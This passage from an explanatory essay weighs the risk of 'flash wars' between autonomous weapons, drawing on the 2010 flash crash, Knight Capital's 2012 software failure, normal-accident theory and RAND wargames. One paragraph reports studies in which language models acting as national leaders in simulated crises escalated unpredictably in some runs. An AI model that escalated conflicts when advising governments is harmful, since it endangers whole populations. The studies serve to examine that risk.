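At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the futures traded, paused trading in them for five seconds. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on CME's behalf that the market reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The mutual fund's software kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause therefore interrupted the feedback without anyone having to find or switch off the software that started it.

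The safeguard did not cover individual shares, where a separate crisis began at about the same time. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves down, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real or the data were wrong. A few trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The inquiry found that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but a market can break down if many firms withdraw at once. Monitors that stop a weapon when its input is unfamiliar could cause a similar problem if they stopped every battery during the same attack.

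The pause in trading took five seconds, but researchers and officials were still disputing the cause of the crash five years later. *The Flash Crash*, which used the exchange's detailed records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three preceding days. Duffy testified that CME's own review had found no evidence of improper conduct. But in 2015, Scharre writes, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash.

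### Knight Capital

Two years after the flash crash, the US broker Knight Capital lost a great deal of money while its staff looked for a fault in their own software. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs what happened.

In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still held a program Knight had not used since 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old program, so when trading opened on 1 August, some orders started the old program on the eighth server.

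The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. It had once included a counter that signaled when the order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the program. The server therefore kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the server.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

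From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the old program by name. The emails were a useful clue, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders.

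The technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old program then started on those servers too. A gun crew could make a similar mistake by blaming a new classifier for a wrong engagement and putting an older, worse one back on every gun.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff could have disconnected it without diagnosing the fault. If the trades came at a steady rate, doing so after five minutes would have prevented eight-ninths of them. The decision should also have been fairly easy, because a broker that stops trading for an hour only loses some business, while an air base that stops its guns may lose its only defence.

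### Why nobody can pause a war

CME could pause the futures market because everyone who traded there had to follow its rules. The pause applied to everyone at once, so nobody gave a rival an advantage by stopping. After the market closed, the authorities undid some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

In war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". No outside body can see both sides' weapons or switch them off, and a side that stops alone risks losing its forces if the attack is real. No one can cancel an engagement afterwards either.

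Talking to the enemy may not help in the few minutes available. In 1983 the Soviets could have used their hotline to Washington to ask whether the United States had launched its missiles. But they would have learned very little from a denial, because a country that had just launched a surprise attack would also deny it.

Two enemies could agree in advance that their weapons would pause after a certain number of shots. Each would need a way to check that the other's software contained the rule, but inspecting the code could reveal how to defeat the weapon. An enemy that knew when the pause would come could also attack during it.

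Scharre concludes that militaries will have to build their own fail-safes. In the feedback model, a pause by one side is enough to end an exchange that began by mistake, if the other side's weapons only return fire. A limit on the number of shots can therefore be useful even if the enemy has none. But this depends on the first shot having been a mistake, and the crew cannot tell whether it was.

Trading can also be paused often without much harm. After the flash crash, regulators introduced a five-minute halt for any major share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Scharre reports that on one day in August 2015, such safeguards tripped more than 1,000 times. Traders can tolerate that many interruptions in a day, but an air-defence commander could hardly accept them.

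### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He attributed this to two properties. A system has *complex interactions* if seemingly unrelated parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, as when a reused setting at Knight started a forgotten program. It is *tightly coupled* if a failure in one part spreads to others so fast that people have little time to step in.

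People can usually work around surprises in a loosely coupled system, and can prepare for failures in a simple one. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

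Perrow also thought such systems are almost impossible to organise well. Surprises are best handled by people on the spot who are free to improvise, but failures that spread quickly require everyone to follow fixed procedures at once.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to manage both, in air traffic control, nuclear power and on US aircraft carriers. Their work became known as research on *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier's flight deck, jets land and take off close together, and many of the crew are young and soon move on. The researchers found that people followed rank in quiet periods, but in busy ones authority shifted to whoever knew most about the problem. Even junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw something wrong. Crews trained constantly,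 checked each other's work and had good reasons to report their own mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that Perrow's explained it better. He found many near misses, some involving the safety measures themselves, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the optimists. La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident.

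One weakness of Perrow's theory is that it is hard to refute. Scharre, who applies it to autonomous weapons, writes that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon", but so is any event with a fixed yearly chance of happening. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 will happen eventually, but its chance of happening within 30 years is about 3%. Commanders need to know the rate, and Scharre acknowledges that it often cannot be predicted accurately.

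The Berkeley group's findings are useful against shared flaws and bad data. If a crew quickly reports an odd engagement, and a junior operator can stop every battery of the same type, the force could prevent most of the harm. This takes constant effort, though. The Gettysburg belonged to a carrier strike group, the kind of organisation the Berkeley researchers admired, and its people still did not speak up firmly enough.

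Good organisation would help much less when opposing weapons respond to each other. As Scharre points out, everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but in a military exchange half of the system belongs to an enemy who wants the other half to fail.

### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at RAND, a US research organisation, about a future crisis in East Asia in which armed forces used AI and autonomous systems widely. In a wargame, people play the leaders or commanders of opposing sides, and organisers work out the results of their decisions. Players in this one could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

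*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental if the state never intended the act, for example because a weapon malfunctioned, and inadvertent if the state meant to act but did not realise that it was crossing an enemy's red line. A wrong engagement is accidental, but a government that switches its weapons to automatic fire to show resolve may escalate inadvertently.

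The players' use of autonomy as a signal is probably the most interesting result, because the feedback model doesn't account for it. Leaders might give up their chance to intervene to make a threat more believable. But one game can show only that such a sequence of events is conceivable, not how often it would happen. Wong and colleagues recommend further wargames and suggest that past wrong engagements by autonomous systems may offer insights into failures of more advanced systems.

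Another RAND project studied combat rather than escalation. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments that adapted a commercial tabletop game, using company-sized US and Russian forces. The researchers changed the game's rules and combat statistics to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in one experiment, and vehicles with AI-enabled awareness of their surroundings in the other. This approach can help planners think through how such vehicles might perform, but the outcome is not independent evidence of the AI's performance because the designers decide how well it works when they write the rules.

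More recent simulations have replaced the human players with AI. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models make decisions for eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a wargame in which AI players faced a military crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They conclude that the source of AI escalation is still unknown and needs research.

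These simulations are relevant to whether governments should ask language models for advice in a crisis, but they provide no evidence about how weapons respond to each other. A language model that plays a leader chooses among actions such as negotiating, imposing a blockade or attacking, and has time to produce an argument for its choice, whereas a weapon's software decides whether to fire at a particular object. The simulations would not help anyone estimate *g* for two air-defence batteries, even if every language model recommended escalation.

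### Whether a flash war is likely

There are several good reasons to think a real exchange of fire involving autonomous weapons would slow down or stop long before it became a war. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a widespread view that military AI will create new risks, including flash wars, and that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation.

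One reason is that wars require political decisions. Governments often choose not to respond to an attack, or to respond much later. When Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. The political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 that only three wars since 1816 had begun because one side struck first, believing it was about to be attacked. Leaders under pressure seem less inclined to rush into war than the idea of a flash war implies.

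This is strong evidence about wars but weaker about the first minute of an exchange. If weapons on both sides can fire without approval, several ships may sink before leaders make their decision. They could still stop, but public anger and military losses would make that harder.

Ammunition also limits how far the exchange can grow. Suppose each side in the feedback model has 16 missiles, the first attack uses one, and *g* is 1.1. The side that fired first runs out after about 28 seconds, so the 17-fold growth never happens. This makes a local exchange much less likely to turn into a major war, but the missiles are gone before a person can step in at 60 seconds, so the exchange is no easier to control.

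Distance also gives people more time to intervene. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second covers 600 metres in 2 seconds and needs about 17 minutes to travel 300 kilometres. Exchanges that take 2 seconds are therefore most plausible between drones or ships at close range, or between systems that jam each other electronically. However, if a weapon's software responds as soon as a radar detects a launch, both sides can fire many missiles before the first one hits. People would still have some minutes to turn the missiles away, if the missiles have a working radio link and an abort function.

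The disagreement depends largely on whether governments will let weapons return fire across a border without approval. If they limit automatic fire to incoming missiles and drones, each side's weapons will destroy the other's munitions, and the exchange should die out. If they also allow automatic attacks on launchers and ships, *g* could easily exceed 1. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to be more willing to accept risky automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also think the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation.

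No publicly known conflict has escalated because opposing autonomous weapons responded to each other. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that there were no known accidental wars, and that military accidents had often raised tensions but had not led to escalation. This record is reassuring about how people behave after an accident, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons because they have rarely, if ever, faced each other with permission to fire.

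The nearest documented case may be from 2003, when an F-16 pilot attacked a friendly Patriot radar, although a person made the decision to fire. According to Scharre, the missile destroyed the radar, and the battery could not fire back without it.
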